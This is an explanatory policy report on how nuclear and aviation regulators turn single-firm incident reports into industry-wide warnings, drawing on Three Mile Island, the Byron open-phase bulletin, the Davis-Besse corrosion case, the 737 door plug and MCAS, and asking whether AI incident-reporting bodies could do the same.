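# How Regulators Turn One Firm's Incident Report into an Industry-Wide Warning, and Whether They Would for AI

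## How one firm's report becomes a warning to its whole industry

In several industries, a company that has a dangerous failure must report it to a public body, which then warns other companies that may have the same fault. This warning step has no common name across industries, so this report calls it "relay". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does it for power reactors, aviation authorities do it for aircraft, and the US Food and Drug Administration does it for medical devices. Software has a looser system, built on public catalogues of known flaws.

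Companies that build artificial intelligence now have to report some failures too, under laws in the European Union and a few US states. It is much less clear whether anyone would pass the lessons on to competing developers. The older industries are the best available guide to what that would take. Nuclear power comes first because its system for passing on warnings once failed badly, and a presidential commission traced where it broke down.

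### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The two plants in this story both had reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). In these reactors, pumps push water through the hot core, and high pressure keeps the water from boiling. A connected tank, the pressurizer, keeps the pressure steady with a cushion of steam above its water. A relief valve on top of the tank opens when pressure climbs too high and should close when it drops. If the valve sticks open, the reactor loses water through it, which engineers class as a small-break loss-of-coolant accident.

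The leak is dangerously easy to misread from the control room. As pressure falls, water in the core starts to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer. The level gauge there rises even though the reactor as a whole is short of water. An operator who trusts that gauge alone will conclude that the system holds too much water and will reduce the supply.

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, according to the 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission). Pressure fell and the water level rose. The operators then interfered with the high-pressure injection system, which pumps emergency water into the reactor, apparently because they relied on the rising level. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a second valve that blocked the leak. The reactor had been running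 at only 9 percent power, and nothing serious followed. Davis-Besse was therefore a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

Eighteen months later, on March 28, 1979, the relief valve at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, opened and failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and the leak went on for more than two hours. The injection pumps started automatically, as designed, but the operators feared that the pressurizer was filling completely and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. For long periods, much of the core had no water over it.

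The Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on 90 percent of the fuel rods. It put the cost of the accident at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, or more if the owner could not refurbish the plant. Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while millions stayed inside. Nobody could yet tell how much fuel had melted. An NRC study suggested anything from zero to a few tons, but a separate analysis by Argonne National Laboratory cast doubt on the process behind that estimate. The reactor is now described as having "partially melted down", the wording in The Black Vault's *Possible Determination of an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence at Three Mile Island*, a repost of an NRC memo with a short introduction.

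The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage that morning, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection pumps alone. Instead they turned the pumps down, the same error operators had made at Davis-Besse. By March 1979, quite a few people understood that error.

B&W and the NRC had both investigated Davis-Besse. More than a year before the accident, a B&W engineer wrote in an internal memo that if the same event had happened at a reactor running at full power, an uncovered core and some fuel damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable". In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had independently analyzed how the level could rise while pressure fell. His analysis went to B&W, the NRC and the Advisory Committee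 on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC.

The manufacturer, the regulator and the regulator's advisers all knew this, but none of them told the utilities. Devanney recounts in *TMI Lessons*, a blog post critical of the NRC, that Three Mile Island's utility later sued the agency for four billion dollars, claiming that its silence about Davis-Besse had caused the loss. Such a claim depends on the regulator having had a duty to warn the plants, and a body whose only job is to receive reports may have no such duty.

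This case supports only limited conclusions, because the Kemeny Commission worked backwards from an accident and knew which memo to look for. In 1978 that memo sat among many others about other problems, and a list of missed warnings compiled afterwards doesn't show how many memos expressed as much concern about problems that never caused an accident. Still, the NRC had more to go on than one engineer's alarm, since staff in three organizations had arrived at closely related concerns. The Reactor Safety Study of 1974, commissioned by the NRC's predecessor, had already found that small leaks of this size were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which NRC licensing concentrated, and could have the same consequences. The Kemeny Commission read that study as implying that the country had by then run reactors long enough that it should have expected such an accident.

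The second caution is that sending a letter, though necessary, might not have been enough to save the reactor. The Kemeny Commission judged the operators' training deficient and several of the plant's emergency procedures inadequate. The procedure for a stuck relief valve did not mention that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve. After an incident in April 1978, an operator at the plant had complained to his superiors about problems with the control room, but the utility took no corrective action. A utility that did nothing about a complaint from its own staff might well have filed away a notice about another company's reactor without acting on it.

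### Six steps from report to remedy

The case divides a relay into six steps. A system can have some of these steps and lack others, and how it fails depends on which ones are missing.

1. Report. The firm tells the public body what happened. If firms report only events that did damage, a case like Davis-Besse never comes in, and the first the regulator hears of the fault is the accident. The detail in the report matters as well. Investigators of Three Mile Island could reconstruct a great deal because B&W had fitted a data recorder for the plant's start-up and never got round to removing it. The NRC did not require plants to have one.

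2. Screening. Someone reads the reports and picks out those that may matter beyond the firm concerned. Where nobody does, reports pile up and the serious ones look like the rest. (The control room had its own version of this problem: more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.) The obvious rule, to pick the events with the worst results, would have passed over Davis-Besse, where low power and a valve closed in time had as much to do with the happy ending as anything the operators understood.

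3. Generic determination. This is the decision that a fault reported at one firm may also exist at others. It requires knowing what the firms have in common, and that takes judgment, because the shared thing may not be the thing that broke. An engineer who saw Davis-Besse as a faulty valve would have had the valve repaired and closed the file. What the plants shared, besides their manufacturer, was a way of reading the pressurizer gauge. Without this step every event stays local. A regulator can also err in the other direction, and one that finds every fault to be general will soon have recipients who no longer open its letters.

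4. Message. The public body writes to the firms that may have the fault and explains what to look for and what to do. The Kemeny Commission was exact about what the utilities had lacked, namely information that drew attention to the correct operator actions. A notice that a valve had stuck open in Ohio would have been true and nearly useless. If this step is missing, the result is the situation of 1978, with the experts informed and the operators not.

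5. Duty to respond. Each recipient must answer, by a set date, whether it has the fault and what it proposes to do. Without that duty the warning competes with everything else on a manager's desk, and the firms that most need it are probably the ones least likely to pick it up. The answers also tell the regulator whether its generic determination was right.

6. Check that recipients acted. Inspectors, tests or later reports show whether the fix exists anywhere outside the reply. Otherwise the regulator holds a file of assurances. Three Mile Island supplies a small example on another subject: the iodine filters did not perform as designed, partly because improper use before the accident had already spent some of the charcoal in them, and the NRC had waived the required test of the filters in the fuel handling building.

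Each step depends on the ones before it but not on those after it. A regulator cannot send a message about an event that nobody reported, and a duty to respond is worthless if no message goes out. But a message still helps firms that want to know, even if they have no duty to respond. So having only some of the steps can be worthwhile, provided they are the early ones. The NRC changed much of its own system after 1979, and other regulators have chosen different combinations of steps.

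### Reporting, publication and exchange among firms

Three other arrangements resemble a relay closely enough that people take them for one.

The most common kind of reporting duty exists for enforcement. The regulator wants to know whether the firm broke a rule, and the matter ends with a fine, an order or a finding that the firm did nothing wrong. Other firms are not involved. One report can serve both enforcement and warning, but the two purposes conflict. A warning needs a frank account of the cause, but a firm that expects a penalty has good reason to let its lawyers write the account, and an agency building a case has reasons to keep it confidential. From outside, a strict reporting law looks much like a complete system even if nobody passes the lessons on to other firms, because reports arrive and officials investigate them, as the NRC did with Davis-Besse.

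When a public body only publishes information, each plant operator has to find it, see that it applies to their plant and decide to act. The Reactor Safety Study shows the limits of this approach. It analysed the kinds of equipment failure and human error that later combined at Three Mile Island, but according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, even the NRC made no systematic use of it in its design reviews. If the regulator could neglect the study, so could a utility. A relay sends the information to a list of recipients and need not be public. That matters when a description of an unrepaired flaw would help an attacker as much as the firm that has to repair it, which hardly ever happens with relief valves but happens constantly with software.

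Firms also exchange information voluntarily, directly or through an industry association. Engineers can do this quickly, and they may speak more freely to each other than to a regulator. But firms outside the group learn nothing, members can withhold anything embarrassing, and nobody has the authority to ask what the others did with the information. The Tennessee Valley Authority engineer had no accident of his own to explain, he got the physics right, and his analysis reached the manufacturer and the regulator, but he had no control over whether it went from them to the other utilities. Voluntary exchange can supply a relay with good information, but it is a poor substitute for one when the firm with the news competes with the firm that needs it.

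### Who receives reports about AI, and two questions

Several public bodies could in principle relay warnings across the AI industry. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, receives reports of "serious incidents" under the EU's AI Act. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports of "critical safety incidents" from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws in New York and Illinois use the same term, and each sets its own threshold for who counts as a frontier developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that evaluate models themselves, so they may find a flaw before any developer reports it.

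Any of them could do what the NRC failed to do in 1978 only if two conditions were met, and it isn't obvious that either would be.

Industry-wide warnings about AI are useful only if a failure in one company's model is a good reason to look for it in a rival's. Davis-Besse held a lesson for Three Mile Island because the same company had built both reactors and their operators misread the same gauge in the same way. AI developers train their own models and keep many of the details secret, so a failure might come from something peculiar to one model. But they also use similar methods on similar data, so their models might share failures. If most failures turn out to be peculiar to one developer, regulators will nearly always determine that a failure is not generic, and warnings to the rest of the industry would not be useful.

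The bodies that receive the reports may also pass them on. The Kemeny Commission complained that the NRC and B&W had disregarded the warnings they had, and an AI regulator could be just as negligent. Even a willing regulator could find that the law prevents it from sharing a report on a failed model, because the report may contain trade secrets or details that would help someone misuse the model, and the firms that most need the warning are the reporting firm's competitors. What do each body's rules allow it to tell other developers, and do any of those rules require it to tell them?

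## How the nuclear regulator warns every plant after one plant's event

The NRC set up an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. Its staff read the plants' reports and looked for problems that might occur at other plants, which had been no one's job in 1978. They did not license or inspect reactors. After twenty years, the NRC abolished the office in a reorganization and divided its work among other offices. The reporting rules that the agency wrote in the same period are still in force.

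### What a plant has to report

An operator usually reports a serious event twice, by telephone and then in writing. Section 50.72 of the NRC's regulations, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, sets the deadlines for the call (current text in the eCFR, the US government's continually updated online copy of its regulations). An operator that declares an emergency must call the NRC as soon as it has told the state and local authorities, and within an hour of the declaration. It has four hours after most sudden shutdowns of a running reactor, and after any safety-related event it plans to announce in a news release. It has eight hours for less urgent discoveries, such as a fault that could have stopped the plant from removing heat from the core.

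Under section 50.73, which the eCFR's *Licensee event report system* gives in full, the operator must send the regulator a written account, called a licensee event report, within 60 days of discovering the event. The requirement includes near misses, so the operator must report a condition that could have kept a safety system from doing its job even if the system wasn't needed at the time. The rule applies at any power level, so the 1977 event at Davis-Besse would not be exempt because the reactor was at only 9 percent power.

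The operator must also make the description clear to readers who know nuclear plants in general but are "not familiar with the details of a particular plant". The report must give the maker and model number of every part that failed, the cause if known, how the staff found the fault, and the name of a person who can answer questions. Engineers at other plants can then check whether they have the same part. But the operator has to mention earlier similar events only if they happened at its own plant, so comparing plants is left to whoever reads all the reports.

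The NRC never receives reports of some failures, because an operator generally need not report the failure of a single component if a backup in the same system was working. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) shortened the list of reportable events further, to spare operators from reporting events "of little or no safety significance". Fewer trivial reports make screening easier, but an event's significance may not become clear until everything else about it is known.

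Plants also buy pumps, valves and relays from the same suppliers, and a separate set of rules, called Part 21, covers defects in those parts. A supplier or operator that finds a possible defect in a safety-related part normally has 60 days to work out whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If it could, the firm must notify the NRC within two days of telling a responsible officer, and follow up in writing within 30 days. A supplier that can't judge the hazard because it doesn't know how its customers use the part must tell the customers, so that they can judge it themselves. The supplier then warns the plants that may have the defect directly, and the NRC doesn't need to write anything.

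Some event reports also serve as defect reports, and the NRC lists them on a public page titled *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*. In a notice on the page, the NRC says that it has not verified that the reports describe defects and that other operators need not act on them. The page therefore makes the reports public but does not pass on a warning to other plants.

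### Deciding that other plants may have the fault

The NRC collects records and reports so that it can decide whether to inspect a plant or alert other operators to events "that may have generic implications", according to an NRC statement justifying the paperwork. Headquarters staff go through the telephone notifications each working day and pass the interesting ones to specialists. Inspectors at the plants add what they have seen. An engineer has to judge, without a formula, whether an event has generic implications by asking whether other plants use the same part, follow the same procedure or rely on the same design assumption.

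The staff can't send some kinds of message on their own. An internal panel, the Committee to Review Generic Requirements, examines proposals that would burden many plants at once, to stop the staff from placing new demands on the whole industry without good reason. NRC procedures show that the agency's directive on the program also requires the staff to tell the Commission, the appointed members who head the agency, before issuing a bulletin or a generic letter.

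These hurdles rise with the burden that a mistake would put on the industry. If the NRC wrongly thinks a fault is widespread and sends only a notice, engineers at a hundred reactors spend an afternoon on it unnecessarily, but demanding an analysis from each reactor would be a much greater burden.

### Four kinds of message

The NRC's generic communications come in four main types, which differ chiefly in what the recipient owes in return.

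| Message | Main use | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Recent operating experience or research | Review it for relevance; no reply |
| Regulatory issue summary | NRC positions on technical and policy questions; invitations to voluntary programs | Usually nothing |
| Generic letter | Technical issues that leave time for consultation | Usually reply in writing |
| Bulletin | Significant and urgent issues | Reply in writing under section 50.54(f) |

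The NRC can issue a bulletin faster than a generic letter, the other type that calls for a reply. According to *Generic Communications Overview*, a set of slides by an NRC manager (Gillespie, 2003), the agency issues a generic letter only after talking to the industry and the public. It can designate a bulletin urgent and issue it without first seeking public comment or sending it to the review committee.

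An operator must answer a bulletin because Section 50.54(f) lets the NRC require a signed statement, under oath, that the agency can use to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the plant's license. The operator may still dispute the fault or propose its own remedy.

An information notice carries no such threat. According to the NRC's *Information Notices* index page, the industry "is expected to review the information for applicability" and to consider what to do. The NRC can send a notice within weeks and with little effort, but it learns nothing from sending one because nobody has to report the result.

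The NRC also issues far fewer information notices than it used to. Its *Information Notices* lists reach number 101 for 1985, 86 for 1992 and 72 for 1996. The NRC issued 24 notices in 2012. In 2025 it issued six, according to its *Information Notices* (2025), and none of their titles refers to an event at a reactor. They cover topics such as identity-card law, quality-assurance rules and a radioactive medical treatment. The first notice on the *Information Notices* (2026) list does report an equipment problem, the degradation of a carbon-fiber composite that plants use to repair pipes.

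Part of this decline is surely because there are fewer events to write about. In the early 1980s, each US reactor shut down unexpectedly several times a year, and now the average is less than once a year. The industry's own channels have also grown. But the NRC could also have become less inclined to write, and the counts alone can't show whether it has. A fairer measure would be what share of the reports with lessons for other plants led to a message, but a list of titles isn't enough to calculate that.

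Bulletins have always been rarer. The NRC's *Bulletins* index for 2012 lists one bulletin, whose history shows the whole sequence from report to remedy.

### Byron: a month to warn, eleven years to finish

A nuclear plant still needs electricity after it shuts down, because pumps must keep cooling the core. It normally gets that power from the grid through three conductors, called phases, and large motors need all three. If the grid supply fails, diesel generators at the plant should start automatically.

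On January 30, 2012, an insulator broke in the switchyard of Byron Unit 2, in Illinois, and one of the three phase conductors came loose. The reactor shut down automatically from full power. Its four main coolant pumps stopped, and several safety-related pumps tripped because the remaining two phases were overloading them, but the backup diesel generators did not start.

The fault was in the logic for disconnecting the plant from the grid. Two relays monitored each safety-related circuit, one measuring the voltage between phases A and B and the other between B and C. The plant would disconnect only if both measured too low a voltage, a sensible guard against false alarms. But only phase C was broken, so the voltage between A and B stayed normal and one relay never responded. The safety equipment stayed connected to a supply that could not run it, and that connection kept the diesel generators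 from starting. About eight minutes after the shutdown, the operators turned a switch to read the voltage between the other pairs of phases and saw what was wrong. They opened the breakers by hand, and the diesels started at once.

On March 1, 31 days after the event, the NRC (2012) sent an information notice to all reactor operators. The notice described the broken conductor, the relay logic and the eight minutes, as well as two earlier events. It required no action or reply.

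In December 2005 the local grid company told the Nine Mile Point plant, in New York, that one phase of an outside power line was carrying no current. The break was at the neighboring FitzPatrick plant and was about 21 days old. In November 2007 staff at Beaver Valley, in Pennsylvania, found a conductor that had been broken for 26 days. Nothing had tripped at any of these plants, because the lines were on standby and carried almost no load. Routine checks had also missed the breaks. At Beaver Valley staff measured the voltage between phases, but the line looked healthy because the type of transformer there can induce a voltage on a dead phase.

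All three operators filed licensee event reports, two in February 2006 and one in January 2008, so reporting worked as the rules intended. Each plant then fixed what it took to be its own problem, with a new alarm at Nine Mile Point and a better test at FitzPatrick. At a 2013 meeting with the industry, NRC staff said they had not known of the design weakness or its importance to safety until the event at Byron.

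It would be easy to be too hard on them. A report that a standby line had been out of service for three weeks reads like a lapse in testing, and it takes some imagination to get from there to a plant whose diesels will not start. Still, the NRC had three reports about two broken phases, the oldest of them six years old, before it told the industry that they belonged together. It took a shutdown from full power to make the connection. (Byron's other reactor had an open-phase event of its own on February 28, two days before the notice went out, according to a list on NRC slides. The same list has later events in Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom.)

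Operators learned about the fault from the notice, but the NRC staff needed a bulletin to find out how many plants had it. NRC records show that the review committee examined the draft on May 2. The NRC (2012) issued Bulletin 2012-01 on July 27, almost six months after the event. The NRC announced that it had sent the bulletin to the operators of all 104 working reactors and to the holders of four licenses for new ones.

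The NRC's questions in the bulletin were too specific to answer with a general assurance. Each operator had to explain how its plant's protection would detect a single broken phase and respond automatically, or what would happen if it did not. The NRC also asked how the plant's transformers were wound and grounded, and whether its procedures called for checking the voltage on all three phases. Operators had 90 days to reply, and any that could not meet that deadline had to say so within 15 days. Arizona Public Service, which operates the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, sent its reply, *NRC Bulletin 2012-01, Design Vulnerability in Electric Power System* (2012), on October 25, the ninetieth day.

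In February 2013 the NRC staff summarized the operators' written replies. At the operating plants, a broken phase could affect one or both of the duplicate sets of safety-related circuits. This confirmed the earlier determination that the problem was generic.

The response then slowed. The NRC (2023) recounts the next ten years in the notice that closed the bulletin. In October 2013 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, offered a voluntary plan under which every operator would fix the problem by the end of 2017. A few months later the institute argued that the rules for automatic protection, which the NRC had cited in the bulletin, did not apply to the new equipment. The completion date slipped to 2018 and then to 2019.

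Meanwhile, the staff worried that plants with the flaw were breaking their license conditions and might have to shut down. They asked the Commission for a formal policy not to enforce those conditions while the work went on. The Commission refused in March 2017. It told the staff to verify the voluntary plan at each plant, add it to routine inspections and then close the bulletin.

Engineering caused much of the delay. Operators first ran the new detectors in a monitoring mode, and at some plants the detectors would have cut off a working grid supply if they had been connected to the breakers. In 2019 the industry proposed that plants that could show the risk was low rely instead on an alarm and a written procedure for operators to disconnect the faulty line by hand. The NRC staff calculated in 2020 that automatic disconnection would not add substantially to public safety and accepted the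 alternative. About 65 percent of operating reactors adopted it. The NRC closed the bulletin on March 6, 2023, a little over eleven years after the insulator broke. Twelve of the reactors covered by the bulletin, including Three Mile Island Unit 1, had shut down permanently before their operators resolved the issue.

The bulletin had stated that the protection "must automatically initiate isolation" of a bad supply, but most reactors ended up without automatic isolation. This could be read as the industry wearing down its regulator, but there is a decent technical argument for the final arrangement, since a false disconnection is also a hazard. Much of the protection probably also came early, from the information notice of March 2012. The operators at Byron needed eight minutes because they did not know what they were looking for, whereas anyone who had read the notice knew to check all three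 phases. At most reactors, the permanent fix prompts operators more dependably to make that check.

### Davis-Besse again, in 2002

The operators who answered the Byron bulletin appear to have told the truth, but a decade earlier one of them, the operator of Davis-Besse, had not. Davis-Besse is the plant where the relief valve stuck open in 1977.

In February 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles that let control rods pass through a reactor's lid. If a crack runs far enough around, the pressure inside can shoot the nozzle out, leaving a hole through which the reactor loses cooling water. On August 3, the NRC sent Bulletin 2001-01 to all operators of pressurized-water reactors, the type in which this can happen. The NRC wanted the plants most prone to cracking to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year.

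Davis-Besse belonged to that group. Its operator, FirstEnergy, asked to wait for a refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then settled for a shutdown on February 16. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced that decision. The NRC's chairman disputed this conclusion.

In early March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity about the size of a football beside it. Cooling water, which contains boric acid in these reactors, had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was left at that spot to hold in the reactor's pressure.

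The extra six weeks attracted most of the criticism, but they probably added little to the damage, because the corrosion had been going on for years. The bulletin also helped, because it prompted the inspection that led workers to the cavity. But that discovery was lucky, since the NRC had written to the plants about cracked nozzles, and the greater danger at Davis-Besse turned out to be the acid.

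In September 2002, an NRC task force on the lessons of the case concluded that the damage had been preventable, and that the NRC, the plant and the wider industry had all failed to review and follow up relevant operating experience. French operators had found a leaking nozzle in 1991, and the NRC itself had sent out generic letters about boric acid corrosion in 1988 and nozzle cracking in 1997. The plants had replied to the letters, but the task force found that the NRC had done little to check what they did afterwards.

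This failure differed from the one before Three Mile Island, when the warning never went out. By 2002 the NRC had sent several warnings and had the answers on file, but it had not taken the last step of looking at the actual reactor lid. The answers were also unreliable. In 2006 the company that ran the plant accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the later shutdown, and it agreed to pay $28 million. A duty to reply under oath makes lying risky, but it doesn't show the regulator which answers are false.

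The NRC sent a new bulletin on corrosion within two weeks of the discovery, and in February 2003 it ordered all operators of pressurized-water reactors to inspect the reactor lids on a fixed schedule. It also rebuilt a central program for screening operating experience, a few years after abolishing the office that had done that work.

### Licenses, inspectors and similar plants

Much of this system would not work in an industry without licenses. Every reactor needs one, so the NRC has a complete list of whom to warn. It can demand a sworn answer because it can revoke the license, and an operator cannot run a reactor without one. A regulator without that power could issue information notices almost identical to the NRC's, but firms could ignore the questions in its bulletins.

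Inspectors matter most at the end of the process. The NRC keeps resident inspectors, usually two or more, working full time at every operating plant. After Byron, inspectors could check whether the new detectors had been installed and what condition they were in. Resident inspectors at Davis-Besse still missed the corrosion there. They had many other things to watch, and nobody can visit the lid of a reactor while it is running. But without inspectors on site, the NRC would have to rely entirely on the operators' letters.

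The industry also has its own warning system, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities founded INPO in 1979, after Three Mile Island, and every US operator of a commercial reactor belongs to it. INPO collects members' accounts of events, sends out recommendations and has teams of engineers visit the plants to check whether members acted on them. It keeps its findings confidential, which encourages members to be frank but prevents outsiders from judging the results. After the Byron event, INPO began to raise awareness of the open-phase problem, according to ETAP, a supplier of power-system software. Members have a reason to follow INPO's recommendations because the industry's insurer takes its ratings into account. The utilities also have an unusual reason to help one another, since few of them compete for the same customers and a serious accident at any plant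 would bring new costs and public hostility for all of them.

The remaining condition is that the plants resemble each other. US commercial reactors come from a handful of manufacturers and follow two basic designs, so a cracked nozzle at Oconee was a good reason to look at Davis-Besse. The resemblance can also be less obvious. The Byron bulletin covered new reactors of the AP1000 design, which does not depend on grid power for its main safety functions. The NRC included them because they still use grid power for equipment that matters to safety, such as battery chargers. The NRC could act without knowing which plants had the flaw, as long as it had a plausible reason to suspect them and the power to make each one check and report back.

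## How airworthiness directives spread a finding, and to whom

When the NRC suspects that a fault is widespread, it usually asks operators whether their plants have it. Aviation authorities can order a fix without asking first. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires everyone who operates a type of aircraft, engine or part to inspect it, change it or stop flying it. The FAA can issue one within a day of an accident.

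The aviation regulator can move that fast because it approves an aircraft's design once, and the manufacturer must build every copy to that design. If one copy has a design fault, the others almost certainly have it too. The regulator can therefore decide in an afternoon whether a problem is generic, which took the NRC six years in the case of the broken phases.

The same arrangement limits who receives the warning. A directive on a Boeing aircraft goes to the airlines that fly it, and Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, gets no instructions.

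### Reports from manufacturers and airlines

Section 21.3 of the federal aviation regulations requires manufacturers and firms that hold approvals for individual parts to report certain failures, malfunctions and defects. In the 2019 wording that LegalFix reproduces, the 24-hour reporting deadline starts only when the firm has determined that a reportable failure occurred. The FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* likewise places the investigation before the decision about reporting.

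The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) does not require a firm to report a failure that it attributes to improper maintenance or use. This is reasonable, because a badly maintained aircraft is poor evidence about the design. But it also gives a manufacturer that tends to blame its customers a reason not to report failures.

Separate reports from airlines make up for some of this. Airlines have 96 hours to file a "service difficulty report" on certain kinds of failure, according to ARSA's *FAA Issues InFO on Service Difficulty Reports*, a note from the trade association for repair stations. The rule covers the detection of a defect as well as its occurrence, so a fault a mechanic finds in a hangar can count even if nothing went wrong in flight. Repair stations must also report serious defects within 96 hours, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Service difficulty reports* (2022). The FAA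 may therefore learn of a fault from an airline or a repair station even when the manufacturer thinks a mechanic was to blame.

### The two-part test

Under section 39.5 of eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA can issue a directive only if it finds that an unsafe condition exists in the product and that the condition is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type ...". A wrench left inside one wing would not qualify, because other aircraft of that design are unlikely to have the same problem. A rattling tray table would not qualify even if every aircraft of that design had one, because it isn't unsafe.

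An FAA safety engineer starts the process by filling in a worksheet, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. For airliners, the agency often also estimates the risk numerically with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. In outline, engineers multiply the fault's expected frequency by the chance that it ends in a crash, the amount of flying the fleet will do and the number of people on board.

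For an ordinary directive, the FAA publishes a proposal, takes comments, and then issues a final rule. If the danger is too urgent for that, the agency can adopt the rule immediately and take comments afterwards. It can act even faster by sending an emergency directive to the owners and operators it knows of. The directive takes effect when they receive it.

An operator that has not complied with an airworthiness directive breaks the law every time it flies the aircraft. The directive applies even if someone has modified the aircraft in the affected area. Anyone may propose a different fix or deadline and use it if the FAA agrees that it is safe enough. The FAA needs sworn replies less than the NRC does, because an operator that ignores a directive can lawfully do little with its aircraft except fly it to a repair shop with permission.

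### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 lost a door plug shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an emergency exit opening on aircraft with too few seats to need the exit. The cabin lost pressure rapidly, but nobody died.

The next day, the FAA sent *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024) to owners and operators of the model. It grounded each aircraft with such a plug until the aircraft had passed an inspection and had any necessary repairs, except for special flights with an unpressurized cabin.

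The FAA grounded the fleet well before it had settled how to inspect it. The directive left the inspection method for an FAA manager to approve. Boeing wrote to the agency on January 8, and the FAA answered with its *Approval of a Method of Compliance (MOC) to Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51*. Two weeks later, officials were still studying results from the first 40 aircraft to write the final instructions, according to NPR's *The FAA says airlines should check the door plugs on another model* (2024).

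The agency published the directive in the Federal Register on January 18 to bind anyone who had not received its first message, and took comments until March 4. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) put the number of affected aircraft on the US register at an estimated 144, and the labor cost of inspecting each at up to $680. *Door Plug Inspections Spread to NG900ERs*, in the trade publication AVweb, counted 171 grounded aircraft, so about 27 were probably on other countries' registers.

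Those aircraft come under their own countries' authorities. By international convention, the authority responsible for a design sends its directives to the countries where the aircraft are registered. Each country then adopts the directive or decides for itself what to do. Thailand's authority, CAAT, listed the door-plug directive on January 6 in its *Air Transport Association (ATA) of America Code 52, Doors* (2024), and the European Union's aviation safety agency keeps a copy in its database. The FAA adopts foreign findings in the same way. On the day it published the door-plug directive, it also published one on jets from Bombardier, a Canadian manufacturer, because some had left the factory without a piece of emergency breathing equipment.

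The 737-900ER, an older Boeing model, can also have a door plug. In *Boeing 737-900ER Mid-Cabin Door Plug Inspection* (2024), issued on January 21, the FAA told the model's operators that the design was "identical" to the one on the 737-9. But the notice was a Safety Alert for Operators, which does not have the force of law. The FAA encouraged airlines to look at the four places where bolts hold the plug and report what they found.

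The FAA had ample evidence that the aircraft were similar, but it seems to have lacked evidence of an unsafe condition in the 737-900ER itself, which the test also required. The model had had no significant trouble with its plugs. Some airlines had voluntarily inspected their aircraft and "noted findings with bolts", but the FAA did not explain them. A notice let the agency pass on a suspicion while it kept reviewing the data.

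The notice appears to have worked, at least at first. Alaska, United and Delta all told NPR within a day or so that they had begun the checks. They had good reason to cooperate, because a visual inspection was cheap, none of them expected it to disrupt flights, and the FAA had just grounded a related model and was openly considering further action. Airlines might be less cooperative if an agency recommended expensive work and had no power to order it.

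### The 737 MAX

The 737-9 belongs to Boeing's 737 MAX family. Five years earlier, the FAA had warned about another fault in that family almost as quickly, but a second aircraft still crashed.

The fault involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software meant to push the aircraft's nose down if the nose rose too far relative to the oncoming air. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, and relied on a single sensor. If the sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to 10 seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the controls, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had asked to leave it out of their manual and the FAA had agreed.

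On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on November 6, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. The account of what followed comes mainly from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but much of its evidence comes from their own documents.

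The directive came quickly, nine days after the crash, and went to the right recipients. It told pilots to follow the existing runaway-stabilizer procedure, which includes switching off the stabilizer's electric motor, if the stabilizer moved without their command and they saw any of nine other signs. The list of signs closely matched Boeing's. One sign was a warning that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, but a software error kept that warning from working on more than 80 percent of the fleet.

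FAA engineers named MCAS in a draft of the directive, but the agency removed the name before issuing it. Stephen Dickson, who later headed the FAA, told the committee that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency, when they needed to recognize the problem and act rather than diagnose it. This argument is reasonable, because emergency checklists do work from symptoms. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who specializes in how people handle complex equipment, disagreed. She told the committee that a failed sensor gave pilots very different cues from an ordinary runaway stabilizer, so they would be slower to recognize the problem. She also objected that the directive required no training.

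The FAA did not yet understand MCAS well when it told the world's pilots how to deal with it. It began its first detailed analysis of the system two months later, in January 2019. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabilizer in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had ever shared the simulator test with the FAA.

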